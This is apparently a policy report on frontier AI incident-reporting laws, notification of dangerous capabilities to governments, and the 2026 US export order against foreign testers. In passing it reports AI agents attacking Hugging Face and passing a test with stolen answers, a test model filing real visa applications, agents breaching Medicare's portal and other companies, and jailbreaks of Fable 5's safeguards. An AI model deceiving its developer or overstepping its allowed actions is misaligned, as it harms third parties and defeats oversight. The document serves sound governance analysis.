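California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. According to Fischer and Presta, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and set a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

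All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

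The fourth category is very narrow because an incident must meet all of those conditions at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably deceived OpenAI by completing its test with stolen answers, and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. But Arnold and Llerena doubted that an attack with limited costs and no injuries showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Californian officials later said that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California, where OpenAI is based, therefore had no right to the report that the company had sent to Brussels.

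The company in the hypothetical case would have to report even less to the three states, because its model broke into copies of real networks on the testers' instructions and did not deceive or harm anyone.

SB 53 does have one provision for models that stay inside a company. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. This could cover the invented case, if the company had assessed the risks of its own staff using the model. The word "any" weakens the duty, because a company that does no assessment may have nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous risk assessments when they must report them and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

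Reports to a state offer some protection against a captured White House, since a governor doesn't work for the president. But access to these reports is limited. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not list foreign governments. Some state laws also restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, and Arnold and Llerena complain that important findings could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They want states to share more with Washington, which has the expertise and authority to deal with threats to national security. If Washington is captured, this would give the states' findings to the captured government.

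### The White House

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that their models have broken out of a test. The White House has demanded reports anyway, after a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic had asked the model to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

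Anthropic notified the State Department on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, declared that companies must "immediately" disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that sells to the government, or fears it, will probably treat the demand as binding.

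The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A defence official makes sense if the reports concern attacks on American systems, but is less reassuring if the worry is that a government will want a hacking tool for itself, because the military would be among the first agencies to find a use for one.

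On 16 October the federal standards body (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines the reportable events more exactly. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition covers development and testing as well as use, and it applies even if no outsider is affected. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. One of its ten practices is to notify the government. The guidance is voluntary, but it covers far more than the state laws do and would easily include the visa applications.

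It would still not cover the hypothetical case, again because the model was following instructions. The definition covers a model that does something forbidden, however trivial, but not one that breaks into most corporate networks on request.

The US government may also give companies more reason to report. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

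### Britain, South Korea, Japan and China

Britain relies on access to models rather than reports. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* describes how, in 2025, OpenAI gave both the UK AISI and its American counterpart early access to its Agent model. The British testers found seven "universal attacks", ways of getting round the model's safeguards, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. In practice, giving two governments access to the same unreleased model is the nearest thing to parallel notification of a capability.

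But the company chooses what to submit and when. Under the arrangement, no trigger obliges it to submit a worrying model, so there is no deadline. Nor does the company have to act on the results, a gap that Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticised. The US government can also press American companies not to share models, as it did in 2026 when it asked for models to be withheld from Britain.

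Under current law, Asian governments would learn little about dangerous capabilities discovered in an American company's laboratory. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that as of July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports about general-purpose AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026, requires companies whose models exceed a set amount of training computation to manage the risks and submit the results to the science ministry. This is closer to a compliance filing than a warning. Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government but does not require them to report dangerous capabilities.

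According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and its guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. A Chinese developer that follows these arrangements notifies only its own government.

### What developers promise

Companies could fill the gap by voluntarily committing to more than the law requires, but their commitments mostly focus on home governments. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more have since joined. They agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body". "Trusted actors" could include a foreign institute, but the home government is the only government the text names.

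Anthropic's promise has the best trigger because it is based on what a model can do and applies before anyone is harmed. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared with other companies' policies, committed it to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ordinary standard. But the only recipient is the American government, so this is relay notification.

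Google DeepMind's promise to "aim to" inform "appropriate government authorities" is looser about both the duty and the recipient. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". Neither threshold obliges OpenAI to notify any government. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that the company published a separate framework in September 2026 for reporting misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, and disclosed six more incidents with it. That framework is useful for incidents, but it would not cover a model that hacks well on command, because such a model is not misaligned.

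*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a rough idea of how much to rely on such promises. In December 2025, it scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which includes transparency, the median was 20%, although a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. The study scored only the written policies, so a company that behaves better than its policy gets no credit.

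In 2023, companies promised the White House, among other things, to share information about dangerous or emergent capabilities with other companies and governments. This commitment was triggered by capabilities and covered more than one government, but it set no deadlines and named no recipients. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of what companies had done, scoring 16 of them on 30 yes-or-no indicators across all eight commitments. Four indicators concerned information sharing: whether the company shared with other companies, whether it shared with government, whether it had a forum for doing so, and whether that forum covered risks. The average score across all eight commitments was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

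These scores are a poor guide to whether a company would warn a government. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so a company that had privately warned a government would have received no credit for it.

OpenAI and Google have both been slow to disclose recent breaches by their AI systems. When one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked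 for comment. If Australia heard late about a breach of its own system, a foreign government that had suffered no harm and didn't know there was anything to ask about could hardly expect earlier notice.

### A capability found on day 0

Suppose the company in the invented case is a large American developer that has signed the EU Code and already sells older models in Europe. On day 0, its new model, which only its own staff can use, breaks into most of the test networks. The table shows what the company must report and by when. The last column shows the requirements if the model instead escaped and attacked a real hospital, causing lasting damage to its systems and a patient's death.

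| Duty or promise | Recipient | Capability found, no harm done | Model escapes, hospital damaged, patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident report | AI Office | Nothing due | Day 2 for the damage to infrastructure, day 10 for the death |
| EU Model Report on the new model | AI Office | On release; never, if the company doesn't release it | On release |
| EU update on models already on sale | AI Office | Within six months, a general description of future models | Sooner, if the incident undermines the earlier safety case |
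| SB 53 incident report | California | Nothing due | Day 15, or within 24 hours if lives are still in danger |
| SB 53 summary of internal risks | California | Within about three months, if the company has assessed them | Within about three months, if the company has assessed them |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, from 2027 | New York and Illinois | Nothing due | Day 3 |
| White House demand of 9 October | Federal government | Nothing due | Immediately |
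| Testing agreement | UK AISI | Whenever the company offers the model | Whenever the company offers the model |
| Promise like Anthropic's | Federal government | Once the model needs stronger protections; no set date | Once the model needs stronger protections; no set date |

In the last column, the company has to tell Washington at once, Brussels by day 2, and New York and Illinois by day 3. This is close to parallel notification, though nobody designed it that way. If Washington ordered the company to stay silent, obeying would breach its obligations in Europe, and the AI Office might hear of the attack from the hospital anyway.

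The official orders the company to stay silent two days after it tells its own government, and no duty to tell a foreign government falls due before then. The earliest duty with a deadline is California's summary, which is up to three months away and required only if the company has written an assessment. The EU might get a vague forecast within six months. Only Anthropic's promise could take effect quickly, and it would send the warning to the government that wants it hidden.

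The company has to provide even the vague forecast only if it has signed the Code. Otherwise, it could try to show compliance with the AI Act in some other way, and it would not have to provide any forecasts in the form the Code prescribes.

The most common proposal for reform would not change the result much. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But the hypothetical test was not a near miss, because the model stayed inside the copied networks and did what the testers asked. The danger was in what other people could do with it.

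Arnold and Llerena go further. They would have companies report the information most likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected results, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The invented result is an obvious sign of advanced abilities. Companies would also report periodically on models they have not released, which would let staff deal with an emergency before writing it up and reduce the pressure to rush assessments before a launch.

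Periodic reports would suit most findings, because nobody at the company would need to decide whether a result is alarming enough to send. But they are too slow for a capability as serious as the one in the invented case, which would need its own short deadline. With quarterly reports, a captured government would have up to three months to classify the result. Even the fastest deadline in the EU Code, two days, would have fallen at the same time as the official's order.

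## The security case for telling the home government first

Developers currently have no duty to warn foreign governments promptly when they find a dangerous capability. There is a serious case for this, because every government that learns of a capability, even a well-meaning one, adds some risk, and the home government is often best placed to deal with the danger.

### The objection

The most familiar worry is leaks. Each recipient has its own staff, contractors and computers, any of which can let a secret out, so the risk grows with the number of recipients. Microsoft faced a possible leak in 2025. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can prepare defences. That July, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into dozens of government agencies and companies,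 according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft investigated whether a leak had led to the attacks. It then limited early notice for participants in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

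The leak is only suspected, but a Chinese security company that passed Microsoft's details to Beijing might have been obeying Chinese law, so information can leak without anyone breaking a rule. Parallel notification sends warnings directly to governments, and an institute that receives a warning about a hacking tool may answer to the same ministers as the country's spies.

Competitors can also benefit from a leak without obtaining the model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that leaked test results can guide rivals towards research they would not have thought promising. For example, news that another company's model breaks into most networks would persuade an unsure laboratory to invest in AI that hacks without help. Leaked test methods may do more harm than leaked results, because testers develop techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous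 abilities, and an attacker could use the same techniques. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises a similar problem with tests of hacking ability and suggests that rival countries cooperate on less sensitive subjects.

Anthropic acted on the worry about rivals in late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic was withholding the information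 from a friendly country's legislature, and White did not cite any order from Washington.

The repair-first argument is strongest for hacking tools. A government wants to fix weaknesses in its power stations and hospitals before anyone abroad learns how easily a model can break into them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House gave this reason in September 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House later dropped the request, in October. Companies do something similar. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders controlled access to Mythos 5 so that they could get ahead of attackers.

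Hersman adds that information about what hostile states and groups are trying to get from AI is largely classified. She wants a structured channel for American developers and the American government to share such information. An intelligence official might know that a particular weapons programme is stuck on a step that a new model can perform, while a foreign institute reading the same warning might see only a good score on a biology test. But Hersman also describes the US government's control of Mythos in June as seemingly "punitive and arbitrary", so she is not arguing that the home government already handles warnings well.

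Allies may want the capability for themselves. A warning about a powerful hacking model identifies the company that has it, and an allied intelligence service could then ask the company for access, put pressure on its local office or try to steal the model. Thurnherr warns that detailed estimates of how people could misuse a model might give a malicious actor a reason to steal it.

Finally, a foreign government is not accountable to the developer's fellow citizens. If British officials mishandled a warning and American hospitals suffered, American voters could not remove those officials. When a company sends sensitive findings abroad against the wishes of its elected government, its unelected executives are also conducting their own foreign policy.

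This last argument is weaker than it looks, because countries share so much software. A British government that cared only about British hospitals would still press software makers to fix the flaws, and American hospitals would get the same fixes. The argument also depends on the home government protecting its own citizens, which a captured government is not doing. The argument is still a good reason to make the list of recipients public, so that voters and legislators can object to the list before a crisis.

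The leak and rivalry arguments are mostly about what a warning contains, so supporters of parallel notification can answer them by proposing warnings that leave out the dangerous details. The repair-first argument is about when other governments receive the warning, so supporters can answer it by proposing a head start for the home government that expires automatically.

### Which information is too dangerous to share

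Thurnherr's framework is a useful test of the idea of leaving out details. It is a guide to what the British and American institutes should share with the wider network of institutes. Information is sorted into three tiers based on whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security.

| Tier | Answers | What to do | Examples |
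|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both questions | Share by default | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | At least one answer unclear, neither a yes | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities | Detailed test methods, forecasts of future capabilities, pre-release test results shared after release |
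| "High Trust" | Yes to either question | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Pre-release test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, companies' reports of cyberattacks on themselves |

Most warnings about a dangerous capability would start in the most restricted tier, because they describe a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. Thurnherr puts such results there for two reasons. Sharing them could help rival countries erode the British or American lead in AI. It could also damage the institutes' relationship with AI companies, which might fear that valuable information would leak to competitors. Companies that don't trust an institute may stop sharing information with it, at least where no law compels them to.

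Parallel notification mostly removes the worry about damaged relationships, but the worry about rival countries remains. The company itself sends the warning, so no institute gives away a secret that a company entrusted to it.

Timing is a bigger problem. The same test results move down a tier once the company releases the model, presumably because much of the information is then public. A government that can delay the release can therefore keep the results in the top tier, as the official does in the invented case. The framework would then recommend secrecy for as long as the official wanted, without anyone having to show that the information was still dangerous.

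Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and suggests splitting them further, since results on one topic, or at one level of detail, may be much more sensitive than others. A short warning is one such subdivision and would probably belong in the "Gray Area". A company would call its model's hacking ability commercially sensitive, but knowing that the model can hack doesn't reveal how the company built it, and it is unclear how much this knowledge would help a rival. Sharing in that tier depends on domestic priorities, however, and in a captured country the leaders set those priorities. For a short warning to work as a safeguard, governments and companies would have to agree beforehand always to send it.

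### A warning without the dangerous details

A minimal warning for the invented case could fit on one page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | An unreleased model, with the developer's name and a reference number |
| Type of capability | Breaking into computer networks without human help |
| Severity | Severe: succeeded within hours against most of the test networks |
| Date | Capability found on 3 March; warning sent on 4 March |
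| Safeguards | A few named staff have access; no customer or outside tester does; no release date set |

A thief could not use the warning to attack a hospital, because it does not name the software the model broke into, describe the flaws the model used, or explain how testers got it to perform so well. The warning also leaves out the model's training and size.

A government that received the warning could tell hospitals and banks to install overdue updates and disconnect systems that don't need to be online. Its institute could check whether models already on sale have a weaker version of the same ability. The government could also ask the developer and the home government questions that nobody abroad would have known to ask before the warning, and they would have to answer, refuse or lie.

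But the warning doesn't identify a flaw, so the recipient could not repair one. It also could not tell whether the test was realistic, whether the safeguards worked, or whether the company was exaggerating to impress investors. If it received ten such warnings in a year, it would struggle to decide which one deserved an emergency meeting.

The METR assessment is an example of sharing a conclusion without most of its evidence. Anthropic was worried enough about rivals to hide most of the supporting evidence, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This suggests that sharing only a conclusion harms a company much less than critics might fear. However, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and White accepted that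 the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. A recipient that sees only the conclusion therefore has to trust the judgement of whoever drew it.

METR reduced this problem by keeping the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A minimal warning could likewise include a line listing what the developer has withheld, such as "full test records" and "list of flaws", so that recipients know what to request. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

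Microsoft's response to the suspected leak is closer still to a minimal warning. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Microsoft kept the affected companies in its program but sent them general written descriptions of flaws instead of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit them. Microsoft evidently thought a description was still worth sending, even to companies that might have to pass it to a government it distrusted.

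The flaws still need fixing, but foreign governments don't need the list for that. The developer can send each flaw privately to the company that makes the software, as security researchers often do. It can then warn governments without giving any foreign ministry a list of ways to break into other countries' hospital computer systems. In the invented case, the official's order would also stop the messages to software makers, so the developer has a good reason to send them promptly.

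Even if a warning leaves out details, a rival can learn from it that the feat is possible, and a spy can learn where the model is. The spy is the more serious problem, because the developer's name may be the most dangerous information in the warning. Replacing the name with a code would not help much when only a few companies could have built such a model. A better precaution is for the developer to lock down the model before it warns anyone. If this takes a day, the delay should apply to every recipient, including the home government, so that a captured government gains nothing from it.

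### A head start that expires

Telling the home government first can allow time for repairs before other governments are told. A comparable system already operates under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Manufacturers file through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

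The Act (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) combines parallel and relay notification. A manufacturer must "simultaneously" notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The Act determines which CSIRT, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. An American company with no main base in the EU notifies the CSIRT in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its importer, its distributor or most of its users. The CSIRT that receives the notification must then pass it, without delay, to the CSIRTs of the other EU countries where the product is on sale.

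The first CSIRT can delay this onward sharing in exceptional circumstances and on cybersecurity grounds. The manufacturer may ask for a delay, but the CSIRT decides. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is withholding the notification and when it expects to share it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out the grounds on which a CSIRT may delay sharing a notification. If the concern is that the information is sensitive, the CSIRT may delay only if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and if limits on how recipients handle the notification would not be enough. One such limit is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how widely recipients may share information.

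| Ground for delay | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects a fix or other protection within 72 hours | After 72 hours at most, even if there is no fix |
| The notification would be enough for someone to build an attack | When a fix or other protection is available |
| The first CSIRT can share enough for others to protect themselves | When a fix or other protection is available |
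| The flaw is part of a coordinated disclosure that the CSIRT is mediating | When delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |
| Another CSIRT has suffered a cyberattack | When that CSIRT reports that it can keep secrets again |
| Another CSIRT seems unable to protect secrets | When it shows that it has dealt with its shortcomings |
| Someone has compromised the platform | When ENISA reports that the platform is secure |

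The ground concerning a CSIRT that cannot protect secrets addresses part of the leak argument, because it lets the first CSIRT withhold a notification from one insecure recipient and still send it to all the others. A similar scheme for AI could withhold notifications from an institute that had just been hacked. But someone other than the home government would have to make that decision, because a captured government could declare every foreign institute insecure.

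Only the ground for delay based on an expected fix has a fixed time limit. When that limit expires, the CSIRT must send the notification, but an official still has to do it. The regulation also doesn't specify whether the CSIRT can then switch to another ground.

### How a security delay becomes suppression

The main safeguard against abuse is that ENISA normally has its own copy, so a CSIRT that withheld a notification would be hiding it from other countries but not from the EU's own agency. But the Act makes an exception for "particularly exceptional circumstances", which applies if the manufacturer indicates in its 72-hour notification that attackers have exploited the flaw in only one country, that sharing would harm that country's "essential interests", or that sharing would itself create an imminent high risk.

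ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, that someone has raised security grounds, general information about the product, and the general nature of the attack. If it thinks the flaw threatens the wider EU market, it can recommend that the CSIRT share the full notification, but it cannot order the CSIRT to share it. The exception has no fixed time limit.

In a hypothetical case, an EU country's intelligence service uses a flaw in a local company's firewall to spy on journalists in other countries. The company notices the attacks but doesn't know who is behind them, and it sends its early warning to the national CSIRT and ENISA. An official then visits and asks the company to mark the fuller notification as touching the country's essential interests. The company agrees, and the CSIRT keeps the full text to itself. ENISA sees the four items, suspects something and recommends sharing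 the full text. The CSIRT replies that it is still considering this. The spying continues, although each step looks like the proper use of a security exception.

The suppression would be incomplete. ENISA would still know that the notification existed and roughly what it concerned. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about exploited flaws, whatever the CSIRT decides. And the official needs the company's cooperation, because the exception starts with what the manufacturer writes in its notification. If the company refused to invoke it, ENISA would have the full copy. The Act therefore protects well against a dishonest CSIRT, but less well against a government that can pressure both the CSIRT and the company, as in the invented AI case.

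The Act would not have required the invented company to report its finding, because no malicious actor had exploited the flaws its model used. But it allows anyone to report flaws and cyber threats voluntarily to a CSIRT or to ENISA, and reporting does not by itself increase the sender's liability under the Act. An AI developer could use this route to warn a European body about flaws its model had found, if the laws of the developer's home country allowed it.

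Delaying notice to other governments until there is a fix would be far more dangerous for AI capabilities than for software flaws. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, the reason for secrecy ends. But a model that finds flaws will keep finding new ones after the first batch is repaired, so officials could always point to some system that still needed protection. Unless the delay had a fixed end date, they could use this to justify never telling the other governments.

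Even a short fixed delay can be too long. A head start of 72 hours, the shortest deadline in the EU regulation, would have given the official in the hypothetical case a day more than he or she needed.

The solution is to split the warning. A minimal warning goes to every recipient at the same time, because it contains little that an attacker could use. The developer puts the test records and other details in escrow on the first day, and they open to the other recipients after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, which only the custodians abroad can extend. Until then, only the home government can read them. An honest home government would lose very little, because it would still see the details first and would only have to deal with questions from allies while it worked.

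The arrangement works better for hacking capabilities than for biological ones. No software update can protect against a model that helps people make a biological weapon, so the home government could fix little during a month of exclusive access to the test records. The records might also be useful to a weapon-maker for years. For biological capabilities, the minimal warning should still go to everyone at once, but the details should perhaps stay in a secure room, where foreign experts could read them under supervision.

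## How Washington kept models from foreign testers in 2026

Britain's AISI had been testing American models for some time before 2026, so it did not always have to wait for a developer's warning. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government learned about a dangerous capability from its own staff and needed Anthropic only to provide the model.

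The US government interfered with foreign testers' access to models twice in 2026. In June it used a legal order that covered all foreigners worldwide, and in September it made a request without a legal order.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff and outside testers, including Britain's AISI, the US government and several private organisations, spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

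At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody.

According to Anthropic, the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix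 the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Sacks described the weakness as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic thought this was badly exaggerated. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. When it later ran the same tasks on other models, three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models, so others could repeat most of the comparison. If the comparison is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 protected very little, because a Chinese model could already do the same thing.

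The company also objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would more or less stop new releases.

The two sides settled quickly. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Lutnick said publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable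 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its foreign partners would get Mythos 5 back.

### The "is informed" letter and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Much of this system works through a public list of items and the controls on each, but no entry covered Anthropic's models. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

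BIS can require a licence for something that is not on the list by writing in confidence to a single company. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the company "is informed" that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The company may apply for a licence, but it cannot make those exports until it has one.

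Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Earlier letters had concerned specific buyers, but this one covered everyone in the world who was not an American or a lawful U.S. resident.

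The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter therefore had two parts, one barring Anthropic from sending the models abroad and the other barring it from releasing them to a foreign national anywhere.

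Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It did not explain which military-intelligence use it meant, or why a provision about those countries should keep out a Canadian bank or a French hospital. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits a new hacking tool better.

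### Whether using a model counts as an export

Neither provision settles whether Anthropic was exporting anything when a foreigner typed a question into Fable 5 and read the answer. This matters for foreign testers, who often use models this way. Rozenshtein, a law professor who has worked on national security at the Justice Department, distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control, and the legal case is much stronger for some than for others.

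| What Commerce would control | How well it fits the export rules | Effect on a tester in London who queries the model online |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Best, since the weights are the technology itself | None, because the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with cyberattacks | Arguable, since the rules treat information needed to develop or use controlled items as technology | Stops the tests that draw out those answers |
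| Any use of the running model | Weakest, since the user receives a service and never sees the weights or source code | Stops all testing |

The letter itself imposed the licence requirement on the models, and the government treated any foreign access as covered. Commerce could defend this by arguing that access amounts to handing over the technology, because foreign users could copy a model's abilities through distillation. They would send the model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this with its models.

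Harvard Law Review doubts that the possibility of distilling a model makes access to it a release of technology. Commerce explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The nearest comparison is software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the converted form of a program that people mostly can't read, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the readable source code. The possibility of distillation seems no stronger a reason to treat access to a model as an export.

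In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. If the bill became law, Commerce would have much firmer grounds for cutting off a tester in London, provided it had first put the model under export control.

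Anthropic complied with the letter but disputed the reasons for it. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left the legal question open. The next developer to receive such a letter will be no surer of its rights than Anthropic was, and will probably also comply before arguing against it.

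### Whether the order reached British testers

As written, the order applied to foreign testers such as AISI. The definition Commerce used covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States and organisations not incorporated there, and AISI is part of a British ministry. Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments when it described the letter. The company switched the models off for all users, so AISI would have needed a special arrangement to keep using them, and it is unclear whether it had one.

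The export order did less damage because AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its staff kept what they had learned. But for 18 days they presumably could not try Amazon's technique on the model, while Washington and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous it was. An opinion from testers who worked for neither would have been valuable. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the American institute, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It does not mention any British test of the new ones.

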